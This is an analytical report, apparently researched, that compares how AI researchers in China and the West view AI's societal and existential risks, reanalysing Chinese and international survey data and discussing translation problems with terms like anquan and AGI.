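# How AI researchers in China and the West see the societal risks of AI, and why their views may differ

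## What is being compared, and the words it is compared in

AI researchers disagree about how much harm AI could do to society, and how soon. The possible harms, or societal risks, range from job loss and surveillance to human extinction. Some leading scientists in Western countries have warned about extinction for years. It was long unclear whether Chinese scientists shared that worry, as Sheehan (2024) observed in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. The answer matters beyond the profession because the United States and China lead the development of the most advanced AI, as The Straits Times (2026) notes in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

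Several of China's best-known AI scientists have warned that AI could end in catastrophe, though press reports from 2026 suggest that few others in the country share the worry. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated", according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025). Zeng Yi, a Beijing professor, signed both a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models and a statement on extinction risk, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The New York Times, in a report that ran in The Star as *Where are China's AI doomers?*, asked why China has so few "doomers", people who expect such a catastrophe, and cited a poll in which 69% of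 people in China but only 35% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Doomsday warnings feel "remote and distinctly Western" to many in China, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026).

Both accounts can be right, because they describe different people. The poll covered the general public. The New York Times reporters quoted a film director, a business-school professor, a technology writer and the founder of a video game company, but no AI scientist. Officials are another group, and they do not all stress the same dangers. In a September 2026 essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, ranked threats to social stability first and cyber threats second, and did not mention extinction (Thorbecke, 2026, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*). But the government's AI safety framework warns that AI may show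 a self-accelerating trend, according to a later column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

"Developers" is an even looser label. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, reported that Chinese developers dismiss the American alarm as hypocrisy, but the word includes founders and product engineers as well as research scientists. Students also need separate treatment. They are easy for academics to survey, but most, even those studying AI, have never run a research project.

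### Who counts as a Chinese or a Western researcher

In this report, Chinese researchers are people who do AI research at universities, state laboratories or companies in mainland China. Western researchers are people who do AI research in North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand. Both groups are defined by place of work, regardless of citizenship or training, because a workplace comes with an employer, a source of funding and local limits on speech, any of which could plausibly produce a difference in views.

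Take a Chinese-born scientist at a company in California. She works under American conditions and so falls on the Western side, but evidence about people like her deserves a separate mention wherever a survey provides it. If Chinese-born researchers in the United States answer as their American colleagues do, upbringing probably explains less than workplace. (Only probably, since people who emigrate may have differed from those who stayed before they left.)

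This report counts a Beijing professor who trained in America as a Chinese researcher. Yao, for example, spent thirty years at leading US universities before returning in 2004 to Tsinghua University, according to Sheehan. His background is not unusual among the Chinese scientists who speak most about risk. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, spent over a decade at IBM in the United States, and Zhang Bo, one of the founders of the field in China, spent two years at the University of Illinois, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Their views are evidence about Chinese researchers, but weaker evidence about the many who never worked abroad.

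The groups overlap most awkwardly at Chinese companies' overseas laboratories. A researcher at one in Silicon Valley counts as Western because she works there, but her employer in China may still care what she says in public, so any quotation from her should be accompanied by both her place of work and her employer. If she worked in Singapore, she would belong to neither group. By the same rule, a researcher at an American company's Beijing laboratory counts as Chinese.

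The line between scientists and officials is also not always clear, because Chinese academics often advise the government. Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University, is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, but he is still a researcher. Wu Zhaohui had been an AI researcher, but he was a vice minister by the time he represented China at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, so his words there count as an official's. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, are prominent in Chinese discussions of AI risk but are not AI researchers.

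Many of these people belong to one of four institutions. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a state-backed non-profit research organisation, founded in 2018, that was among the first in China to develop large language models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, also state-backed, is one of the country's most active centres of AI safety research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the national academy for the natural sciences and runs its own research institutes, including the Institute of Automation, where Zeng works. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions that has represented China since February 2025 in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes.

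### The range of risks

The range starts with harms that AI already causes or soon could. The New York Times report lists several that worry people in China, including job losses, sexually explicit deepfakes and users' dependence on AI companions. The range then extends to attacks in which someone uses AI as a weapon, for instance to disable a power grid or design a pathogen, and then to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or causes humanity to permanently lose control over its future.

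Singer and colleagues divide this range into immediate and catastrophic risks, as much Western writing does. Chinese scientists have divided it differently. Zhang separates deliberate misuse (滥用) from accidents (误用), because he thinks misuse calls for law and accidents call for testing and supervision. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, contrasts sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, with slow ones, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser, and he counts the spread of low-quality AI text among the slow ones. A researcher who thinks in Huang's terms could be very worried about AI and still find that neither option fits well on a questionnaire that offers only "immediate" and "catastrophic".

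Even "loss of control" can mean different things. Zhang said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was talking about neural networks that engineers cannot reliably control, which is a much milder concern than an AI that nobody can switch off.

How likely a risk is, how soon it might arrive and how much attention it deserves today are also separate questions. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI (artificial general intelligence, which matches humans across most intellectual tasks) could escape control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The ranking alone could make the think tank look sceptical of the risk. Similarly, Gao co-wrote a paper in 2021 which argued that an AI able to improve itself would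 lead to catastrophe unless people took countermeasures. In 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility, which is compatible with the paper's argument.

### What researchers believe, say and work on

A researcher's private attitude, public statements and choice of work are different things, and the evidence for each is different. Anonymous surveys come closest to measuring attitudes, provided respondents trust the anonymity. Speeches and signatures show what researchers say publicly, while papers and budgets show what they work on.

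Statements made in China are hard to interpret because speakers know that the Party sets limits. Logogram argues that experienced public figures generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that some repeat messages they have been told to promote. Where the leadership has not settled on a position, experts have considerable room to speak, and what they say is some guide to what they think. Silence is even harder to interpret. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet of China's wider AI debate to "control, not consent".

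A statement can also exaggerate concern. Logogram calls it plausible that some Chinese experts talk about AI safety mainly to be counted among the world's farsighted technologists. It is less likely that they were performing for a foreign audience, because most of the remarks Logogram collected were in Chinese, many came from events with exclusively Chinese audiences, and nobody had promoted them abroad.

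Huang, the head of BAAI, signed the pause letter and has called for as much investment in managing risks as in development, yet BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou has also complained of an imbalance between safety and capability, and his laboratory supports one of the largest clusters of safety research in the country. Huang may still be as sincere as Zhou, since the head of a state-backed institute does not choose its budget alone, and Huang himself doubted that equal investment was achievable.

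Doing safety work also doesn't prove that a researcher fears AI. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells safeguards for AI systems, and so has a commercial reason to stress the dangers. Sheehan found that China's leading AI companies had published little safety research by 2024 compared with their American counterparts, but their employees' opinions could be quite different from what the companies' publications suggest.

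### Anquan: safety, security or both

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", so a translator into English usually has to choose between them. English-speaking specialists generally use "AI safety" for work on harm that AI systems might do, and "AI security" for protecting the systems from attack. The word occurs twice in the title of one draft national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and the translator rendered it first as part of "cybersecurity" and then as "safety". The 2021 paper that Huang wrote with six colleagues has "security risks" in its English title, though its subject is AGI that people cannot understand or control, which most English-speaking researchers would call a safety problem. Some translators give both words. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the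 newsletter ChinAI, puts "Safety/Security", and Sheehan does the same when the context is unclear.

The word also covers political control of what AI systems produce. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, released standards that list 31 "main safety and security risks" for developers to guard against. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. An engineer in Beijing who works on *anquan* may therefore deal with risks from chemical weapons, hackers or what a chatbot tells people about Taiwan.

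China Media Project concludes that Western observers who see a shared concern about catastrophe are partly misled by the word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. Its main example is a pledge on AI *anquan* that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Ten of them also had input into the regulator's standards, so China Media Project infers that the signatories probably understood the pledge as putting political security first. But this overlap shows only that the same firms deal with both meanings. They have to satisfy the regulator before they can launch a model, whatever risks their researchers worry about.

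Context sometimes partly settles the question. In the official English version of a July 2024 document, the Party leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause came in a subsection on public security, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, and the document dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. From this, Sheehan inferred that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind rather than censorship. He could not tell which threats, because an official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while a later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology".

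A survey question has no surrounding text to show which meaning of a word is intended. If a Chinese questionnaire asks whether AI *anquan* deserves more attention and an English one asks about "AI safety", the two groups of respondents could agree at the same rate while worrying about quite different things.

### 通用人工智能: AGI or general-purpose AI

The second troublesome term is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), literally "general artificial intelligence". It can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", a system that can do many kinds of task but may not match human ability.

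In April 2023 the Politburo declared that China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能 and to preventing its risks. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* translated the term as "general artificial intelligence" and treated the sentence as a decision to promote the technology. The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated it as "AGI", used the weaker "pay attention to" for "attach importance to", and opened with the leaders' concerns about the risks of AGI. The first presented the sentence to English readers as industrial policy, and the second as a warning about a technology that did not yet exist.

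The same trouble arose over a line in the 2026 five-year plan about exploring paths to develop 通用人工智能. A post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, interpreted the line as a commitment to build AGI, and a commenter replied that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was the better translation. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* also reads the term as AGI when it describes local government programmes, and its argument would be weaker if those programmes were about versatile chatbots.

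Specialists disagree about what the Chinese term usually means, even within one research centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In a note to CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, the translator chose "general purpose", reasoning that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI rather than one that resembles human cognition. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, also of CSET, told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the Chinese and English terms interchangeable. They trace the Chinese term to Pei Wang, a colleague of the AGI advocate Ben Goertzel, who proposed it for the same concept. They add that Chinese authors often put "AGI" in brackets after it. The meaning is plain in those cases, but much less clear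 when a government plan or survey question uses the term without the brackets. A survey respondent who has a capable office assistant in mind will expect it sooner, and fear it less, than one who imagines a machine that can do any intellectual work.

Even two researchers who both mean AGI may picture it differently. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level intelligence to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden burst of progress as software improves itself. Someone who expects slow progress has less reason to fear a sudden loss of control, and can reasonably answer the same question with less alarm.

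## What surveys inside China have found

Most of the numbers on how people in and around Chinese AI research see the technology's dangers come from three online surveys. Zeng and Sun's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* reports what 1,032 people thought in 2021 about machines at least as intelligent as humans. Zeng, the Beijing professor who signed the pause letter, also wrote the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) with three colleagues. It covers 566 people's reactions to that letter. Corvino and Li's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024) covers 1,028 students at two Beijing universities.

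None of the three teams drew a random sample of AI researchers. The newest of their results date from April 2024, and AI has changed so much since then that many respondents may now think differently.

### The 2021 survey on strong AI

Zeng and Sun posted 13 questions online and shared them through WeChat, China's main messaging app, from 18 May to 14 July 2021. Respondents were anonymous and could skip questions. Zeng and Sun defined their terms in advance, which removes much of the ambiguity of 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. They defined AGI as AI that matches humans in every aspect of intelligence and can do every task humans can, and superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in every aspect. "Strong AI" covered both. Respondents who read these definitions were very unlikely to have had a versatile chatbot in mind, and ChatGPT had not yet been released.

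The published percentages correspond to 146 AI scholars and 152 AI developers, together 29% of the sample. The rest did not work in AI: 282 came from other natural sciences, 55 were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and 397 had other occupations. Some of the 146 AI scholars may never have run a research project, because Zeng and Sun describe the people they mainly reached as young and middle-aged "AI-related students and scholars", along with participants from other fields.

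In the whole sample, 68.41% said that strong AI poses an existential risk to humans, and 77.13% said that it should be developed. Respondents outside AI were more likely to see an existential risk than those in AI, so the figure for the AI group must be below 68.41%. Support for development was weakest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, but 35 of the 55 were still in favour.

These two majorities are so large that they must overlap. Suppose everyone answered both questions. Then 31.59% did not say that strong AI poses an existential risk, and 22.87% did not say that it should be developed. Even if nobody belonged to both of those minorities, together they would make up only 54.46% of the sample. The other 45.54% must have held both views. The true share could be as high as 68.41%, if everyone who saw the risk also favoured development, and it would be about 53% if the two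 answers had nothing to do with each other. At a minimum, two-thirds of the people who saw an existential risk wanted strong AI anyway. (The calculation seems safe even though respondents could skip questions, because both percentages match whole numbers of people out of the full 1,032: 706 and 796.)

Zeng and Sun report separate results for 63 participants with academic honours, such as fellows of China's main computing, automation and AI societies or scholars chosen by BAAI. Of the groups in the three surveys, this one comes closest to representing senior Chinese AI scientists. Among those who answered each question, 72.13% saw an existential risk and 79.03% favoured development. These percentages are consistent with 44 of 61 people and 49 of 62, so at least 30 of the 63 held both views.

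A group this small can't support fine comparisons. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people. With p = 0.7213 and n = 61, the margin is about 11 percentage points, so the true figure among scientists of this kind could be anywhere from about 61% to 83%. Even that range assumes that the 61 were drawn at random from China's honoured scientists, but the organisers invited them through the societies and BAAI. The result doesn't show that honoured scientists worried more than everyone else, because 44 of them saw a risk, and about 42 would have if they had matched the full sample exactly.

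Respondents did not expect strong AI soon. The most popular date was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun report that 89.08% of the sample, and 87.88% of the respondents in AI, chose some date, including "after 2120". The rest apparently thought that strong AI would never arrive. Corvino and Li misread this total as meaning that around 90% expected strong AI only after 2120, in which case hardly anyone expected it this century. Zeng and Sun make this mistake easier by presenting the total next to the date by which foreign experts thought strong AI 90% likely, which is a different quantity.

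The honoured scientists were also asked which animal's level autonomous AI, meaning AI that can adapt to challenges in its surroundings, would reach by 2030. The percentages again fit 62 people, which would mean that 17 expected no such AI by then, 13 expected it to reach the level of a fruit fly at most, ten chose the rat and three chose humans. So although most of these scientists called strong AI an existential risk, they almost certainly did not expect it by 2030.

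Zeng and Sun's write-up contains at least one error. In one passage, 68.51% of respondents think humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI, and 68.99% think strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans, but the two figures are swapped in a later passage. They differ by only five people, so the error makes no real difference, but it is a reason not to rely on the second decimal place of the write-up's other figures.

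### What "risky, yet should be built" can mean

Respondents could say that AI poses an existential risk and still want to build it without contradicting themselves, because the question about existential risk did not ask how large the risk was. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 60% could both have answered yes, but only the second would have an obvious reason to oppose development.

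Concordia Consulting, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, wrote in its online summary *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023) that this combination of answers suggests respondents "think the risks are controllable". The answers on coexistence give this some support. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 37% of the sample must have said both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that it can live in harmony with humans, whichever of the swapped figures is correct. These respondents saw catastrophe as possible but avoidable.

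The written answers are harder to reconcile with confidence that strong AI can be controlled. When asked to describe its risks in their own words, respondents most often mentioned its uncontrollability, and some also mentioned the destruction of humanity. Unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor were other common answers, and a smaller number feared enslavement or "machine tyranny". Some of the honoured scientists worried that people would be unable to constrain such a system or that it would compete with them for resources. Respondents may have thought that nobody could control such a system yet, but still expected researchers to learn how before anyone built one.

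Respondents may have favoured development as much because strong AI seemed distant as because they felt confident. Most expected strong AI in 2050 or later, if at all, and it is easy to acknowledge a danger that far away without wanting to stop today's research. The state-affiliated think tank described in AI Safety in China reasoned in much the same way about loss of control. A respondent who thought this way in 2021 might answer differently if they came to expect strong AI within a few years, so the 77% in favour of development is probably the most dated number in the survey.

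Others may have thought the benefits worth the risk. When Zeng and Sun asked about benefits, 73.06% of the sample wrote something positive, most often that strong AI would take over or extend human labour and so raise productivity. The honoured scientists also mentioned preventing natural disasters and exploring the universe. Only 3.97%, or 41 people, wrote that there were no benefits, that the benefits were unclear or that the harms outweighed them, though nearly a quarter left the question blank. In the same sample, 706 people had said that strong AI poses an existential risk, so very few of them can have seen that risk as a reason to reject the technology altogether.

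Some of the overlap, including the 37% who combined existential risk with harmony, may instead come from people's tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire asks. Each of the main questions got a majority of yes answers.

The survey cannot show how many respondents reasoned in each of these ways. To find out, Zeng and Sun would have had to ask for a probability, and whether development should go ahead now or only once someone had solved the problem of control. They conclude that halting work on strong AI would go against what most respondents wanted, but that nobody should ignore the existential risks. Zeng campaigns for caution, so he and Sun deserve credit for reporting the majority for development so plainly. In an interview with China Daily, *Superintelligence development* (2026), he explained why safety should be the top priority.

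### The 2023 survey on the pause letter

Zeng's team used the open letter to ask about a concrete proposal. The Future of Life Institute published the letter on 29 March 2023, and by 4 April, 566 people from most of China's provinces had answered the team's anonymous online questionnaire. About 92% of them already knew of "giant AI models", and 85% had used a product based on one.

Respondents were split almost evenly between supporting a pause, opposing one, and thinking it would not work. In the survey, 27.39% supported the letter's proposal to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Another 5.65% wanted to halt all research on large models for six months, bringing total support for some kind of pause to 33.04%. Another 30.57% opposed a pause, and 29.51% thought it would not work.

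People who worked on large models, whose work the pause would have interrupted, seem to have opposed it more than others did. Of this group, 45.71% were opposed. That percentage and another that the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence gives for the same group fit 32 people out of 70. An earlier sentence in the write-up mistakenly gives 45.71% as the share of opponents who worked on large models, but no whole number of people makes up 45.71% of the 173 opponents. That leaves 141 opponents among the other 496 respondents, or 28%. The 17-point gap is more than chance alone would usually produce between groups of this size, for which the margin of error is about 12 points. Even so, more than 27% of the people who worked on large models supported some kind of pause.

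Most respondents who opposed the pause still supported mandatory rules. The team also asked whether an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large model used in social services, and 90.81% of the sample said yes, including 82.66% of those who opposed the pause. Support was 93.22% among other AI and machine-learning professionals and 81.43% among the large-model practitioners, or 57 of the 70, so at least 19 of the 32 practitioners who opposed the pause must have supported mandatory rules.

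This survey is better evidence than the 2021 one that Chinese practitioners considered AI's risks manageable, because it asked about two remedies and many respondents rejected one while accepting the other. But the pause demanded more of researchers than the framework did. It would have stopped their work for six months, whereas the framework had no stated content and applied only to models already in public use, so researchers could support it without giving anything up. The framework also did not address dangerous models that a company trains but does not release. The 90% support for it therefore shows little more than that few respondents objected to regulation in principle.

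Respondents gave more detail about their reasons in their comments. Supporters of a pause worried that large models were opaque, that people could lose control of them or misuse them, and that regulators had no effective methods yet. Some feared threats to human existence or wondered what would happen if a model became conscious. Some of those who opposed or doubted the pause thought that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, while others wanted development and governance to advance together. Others thought a real halt was impossible and the call for one was "just a show". Still others thought the technology did not warrant the letter's level of concern, because large models were overrated and would not lead to real intelligence.

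That last group makes it harder to read opposition to the pause as optimism. Researchers who think that large models are a dead end have no reason to pause or fear them, but on the questionnaire they look the same as colleagues who expect great things from them. Doubts about whether a pause could work also don't show how risky a researcher thinks AI is, since someone can be frightened of AI and still think that a six-month halt would achieve nothing.

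Respondents were otherwise optimistic. Of all respondents, 86.04% expected the continued development of large models to affect society somewhat or very positively, and 84.1% expected the same for themselves. Psychologists and cognitive scientists were the most worried about society, with 23.52% expecting a negative effect, but that could be as few as four people out of 17. In both of the team's surveys, people in AI were less worried than people in other disciplines, and the team suggests that AI researchers could learn from those disciplines' concern.

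### The 2024 student survey

Corvino and Li surveyed students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the two most prestigious in China, from 18 to 20 April 2024. The respondents came from the general student bodies, so few of them can have done AI research. But graduates of the two universities staff many of the country's laboratories and ministries, so the students' answers give some idea of what China's future researchers and officials thought as students.

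The two authors recruited through each university's "Treehole" (树洞), an online platform open only to current students, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80). The 1,028 valid responses came almost equally from the two universities, and about 60% were from men. The questions mostly followed the wording of earlier American polls. The table gives the results as percentages, and "neutral" includes uncertain respondents.

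| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Large-scale AI development should pause for at least six months worldwide | 35.2 | 21 | 43.3 |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| AI will develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 25.7 | 13.6 | 60.7 |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3 | 19.0 | 63.7 |
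| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | 17.5 | 32.6 |

(The summary at the head of the article drops digits from two of these figures, so that support for regulation appears there as 31% and doubt about safety without cooperation as 7%.)

The 80% of students who expected more good than harm is close to the 86% of respondents who expected a positive effect on society a year earlier. Support for a pause was also similar, at 35% among the students and 33% in the 2023 survey. Outright opposition was much higher among the students, at 43% compared with 31%, but the 2023 respondents could also answer that a pause would not be effective, and nearly 30% did. Students who doubted that a pause would work had to choose between disagreeing and staying neutral.

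The answers about extinction are harder to reconcile with the earlier figures. Only 17.32% of the students thought AI could threaten the human race, while 68.41% of respondents to Zeng and Sun's survey saw an existential risk. The students may really have been less worried than the older and more varied group of 2021, but much of the gap probably comes from differences between the questions. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, which by definition is at least as capable as humans, so respondents could call it dangerous without believing anyone would ever build it. Corvino and Li asked about "machines with AI", and the third of students who doubted that AI would ever be more intelligent than humans had little reason to fear extinction. Corvino and Li also asked how worried the students were, and many people accept that something is possible without worrying about it.

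Corvino and Li also had the students rank possible causes of human extinction. AI that does not share human goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. It also came last among American adults in the poll the question came from. In a separate ranking of AI risks, surveillance and loss of privacy came first, with 26.64% of first choices. Existential risk came second by first choices, but third, after misinformation, when Corvino and Li also counted lower choices.

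The same students ranked AI last among threats to humanity but ranked extinction near the top of their concerns about AI. These results are compatible because each ranking only compares the items on its own list. A student could think nuclear war is much more likely than AI to end humanity and still consider extinction a more serious AI problem than biased algorithms. Only just over a quarter of the students put surveillance first. Still, the Chinese state uses AI-assisted cameras widely, so their choice suggests that respondents did not avoid every politically awkward answer.

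Fear of the authorities could still have affected some of the results. Corvino and Li acknowledge that people under an authoritarian government may give the answers they think acceptable, and the students had to supply their WeChat IDs to be paid. On the two most clearly political questions, about regulation and cooperation with the United States, most students gave answers in line with government policy. Corvino said in an online discussion that the students had treated the survey as "incredibly casual" and were mostly amused by it, though he said this was only his impression.

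Tsinghua students, who reported more familiarity with AI, were less likely than Peking University students to think it would ever surpass human intelligence. In 2021, Zeng and Sun similarly found that people in AI and the natural sciences were more likely than humanities scholars to say that strong AI would never arrive. In both surveys, people more familiar with AI were more doubtful about how far it would advance. It is unclear whether this still holds, because both groups answered before the systems of the past two years existed.

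### Newer surveys, of other people

More recent Chinese surveys cover other groups. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *中国公民对人工智能的认知及态度分析* ("An analysis of Chinese citizens' understanding of and attitudes to AI"), used the country's fourteenth national sample survey of scientific literacy. Their work is a far better guide to the general public than any of the three older surveys, but it does not single out people who build AI. *Generative AI adoption and ethical perceptions*, by Pathak, Zhang and colleagues, surveyed researchers at Chinese universities, but it compared medical with non-medical researchers and focused on how generative AI affects research integrity. *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (July 2026), surveyed physicians. Neither of these last two papers shows what AI scientists think, though a headline about the views of "Chinese researchers"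 or "Chinese experts" on AI could be based on either.

Since 2024, nobody appears to have published a survey of AI researchers in mainland China about the technology's risks to society. The most recent figures for people who build AI there are from Zeng's team, which collected them in the week after the pause letter. The team seems to have surveyed 70 people working on large models and a somewhat uncertain number working elsewhere in AI.

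## How far Chinese and Western surveys can be compared

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how large samples of AI researchers in China and in the West answered the same questions. The nearest substitutes are international surveys in which some respondents worked in China or took their first degree there. These surveys give fairly good evidence that researchers who studied in Asia have expected very capable AI sooner than those who studied in North America. There is weaker evidence that the two groups worry about different things, and hardly any that either is more optimistic about AI overall.

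### Who answered the international surveys

The largest of these surveys comes from University College London. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports answers given in June and July 2024 by 4,260 researchers who had recently published AI papers. Three-quarters said their jobs mostly involved AI, and 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% said the benefits were greater or the two balanced, and 9% said the risks were greater. In reply to an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 3% gave answers that the survey team classed as existential risk.

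AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has run surveys that focus on forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, a 2016 survey answered by 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which expanded to six conferences and journals and got 2,778 responses. A team with some of the same members surveyed 524 researchers in 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports their answers about policy, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports their predictions.

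The 2016, 2019 and 2023 surveys mostly divide respondents by where they took their first degree, but this report divides researchers by where they work. The two often differ. Grace and colleagues warned in 2017 that many of their Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia. In the 2019 survey, about 62 of the people who answered questions on military AI had first degrees from China. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), another paper from the same survey, reports only 21 respondents living there, though another 72 did not give a country. The pattern is at least as strong in newer data. Of the AI researchers in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 265 came from Asia but only 98 lived there, so at least 63% of the Asian-born researchers had moved away.

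"Asian" figures from these surveys are therefore largely about emigrants, and they include people from other countries, such as India, Japan and South Korea. They are useful for studying how upbringing and education affect views, but are poor evidence of what researchers working in China think.

The University College London survey is more promising because the team asked respondents where they worked. Of the 3,765 who answered, 8% (about 300 people) named China, far more than the 70 large-model practitioners in the 2023 Chinese survey. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report this group's answers separately in their paper, but they did compare researchers in the United Kingdom with the rest and found no substantial differences on major issues. If the team has published a similar comparison for China, it is most likely in its longer project report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

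A group of 300 is big enough to reveal large differences but may miss small ones. If the share of people giving a certain answer is about p in both groups, the gap between the groups has to exceed roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, where n₁ is 300 and n₂ is the remaining 3,465.

- On the balance of benefits and risks, where p is 0.87, a gap of 4 percentage points would be enough.
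- On whether AGI is inevitable, which 51% of all respondents believed, the gap would have to be about 6 points.
- On existential risk as the top worry, where p is 0.034, it would have to be just over 2 points.

A margin of error of two percentage points is more than half of the 3.4% being measured. If researchers in China named existential risk at the same rate as researchers elsewhere, about ten of the 300 would do so, and a count of six or sixteen would still be consistent with no difference. A sample of this size would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if the true rate in China were roughly double the rate elsewhere. These estimates also assume random samples, but the respondents were volunteers who answered in English.

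### When researchers expect human-level AI

The best-known regional difference concerns timing. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they call high-level machine intelligence. Respondents as a whole gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. The figure was 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and 74 for those who had studied in North America. China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, were even further apart, at 28 and 76 years.

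A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. After adjusting for gender, seniority, citations and how they had asked the question, Grace and colleagues found that the North American group expected to wait about 2.9 times as long as the Asian group (a difference of 1.05 on a natural-log scale). The European group expected to wait about 1.7 times as long as the Asian group.

However, the Asian group did not give the earliest estimate for every job. Asian and North American respondents both thought machines would be able to replace truck drivers in just over ten years. The Asian group's estimate for shop assistants was 10 years and the North American group's was 20, while their estimates for surgeons were 31 and 41 years. For AI researchers, the Asian group estimated 109 years, the North Americans 124 and the Europeans 80. A general tendency among Asian respondents to give low numbers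 would not produce this pattern.

The difference appeared again in 2019, though less clearly. Zhang and colleagues report that forecasts from researchers who had studied in Asia were 49% shorter than those from researchers who had studied in North America. They seem to have read a coefficient of −0.495 on a logarithmic scale directly as a percentage. Converted properly, it means that the forecasts were about 39% shorter. The paper's text and its table of results are also inconsistent about whether the difference remains statistically significant with every variable included. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites the result to add that it would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing many variables. The 2019 result would be weak evidence on its own, but it counts for more because the much stronger 2016 result was in the same direction.

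In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. This gap isn't directly comparable with the 44-year gap of 2016, because the earlier figure leaves out the Europeans, whose forecasts were closer to the Asian ones. Everyone's forecasts had also become shorter by 2023. The overall estimate was then 2047, only 24 years away, so a difference of 11 years was still large.

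The overall estimate had moved 13 years closer since the previous round in 2022, so a single year of AI progress changed researchers' expectations by more than the 11-year regional gap. After three more years of rapid progress, that gap may have changed.

It is also unclear whether researchers inside China share these early expectations. In Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey, the most popular date for strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Respondents to the 2019 international survey collectively gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The two surveys used different statistics and definitions, and most of Zeng and Sun's respondents did not work in AI, but these results don't suggest that people in China expected strong AI decades before their foreign counterparts. The early forecasts may have come mainly from Asian researchers who publish at international conferences,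 many of whom had left Asia.

### How much the wording matters

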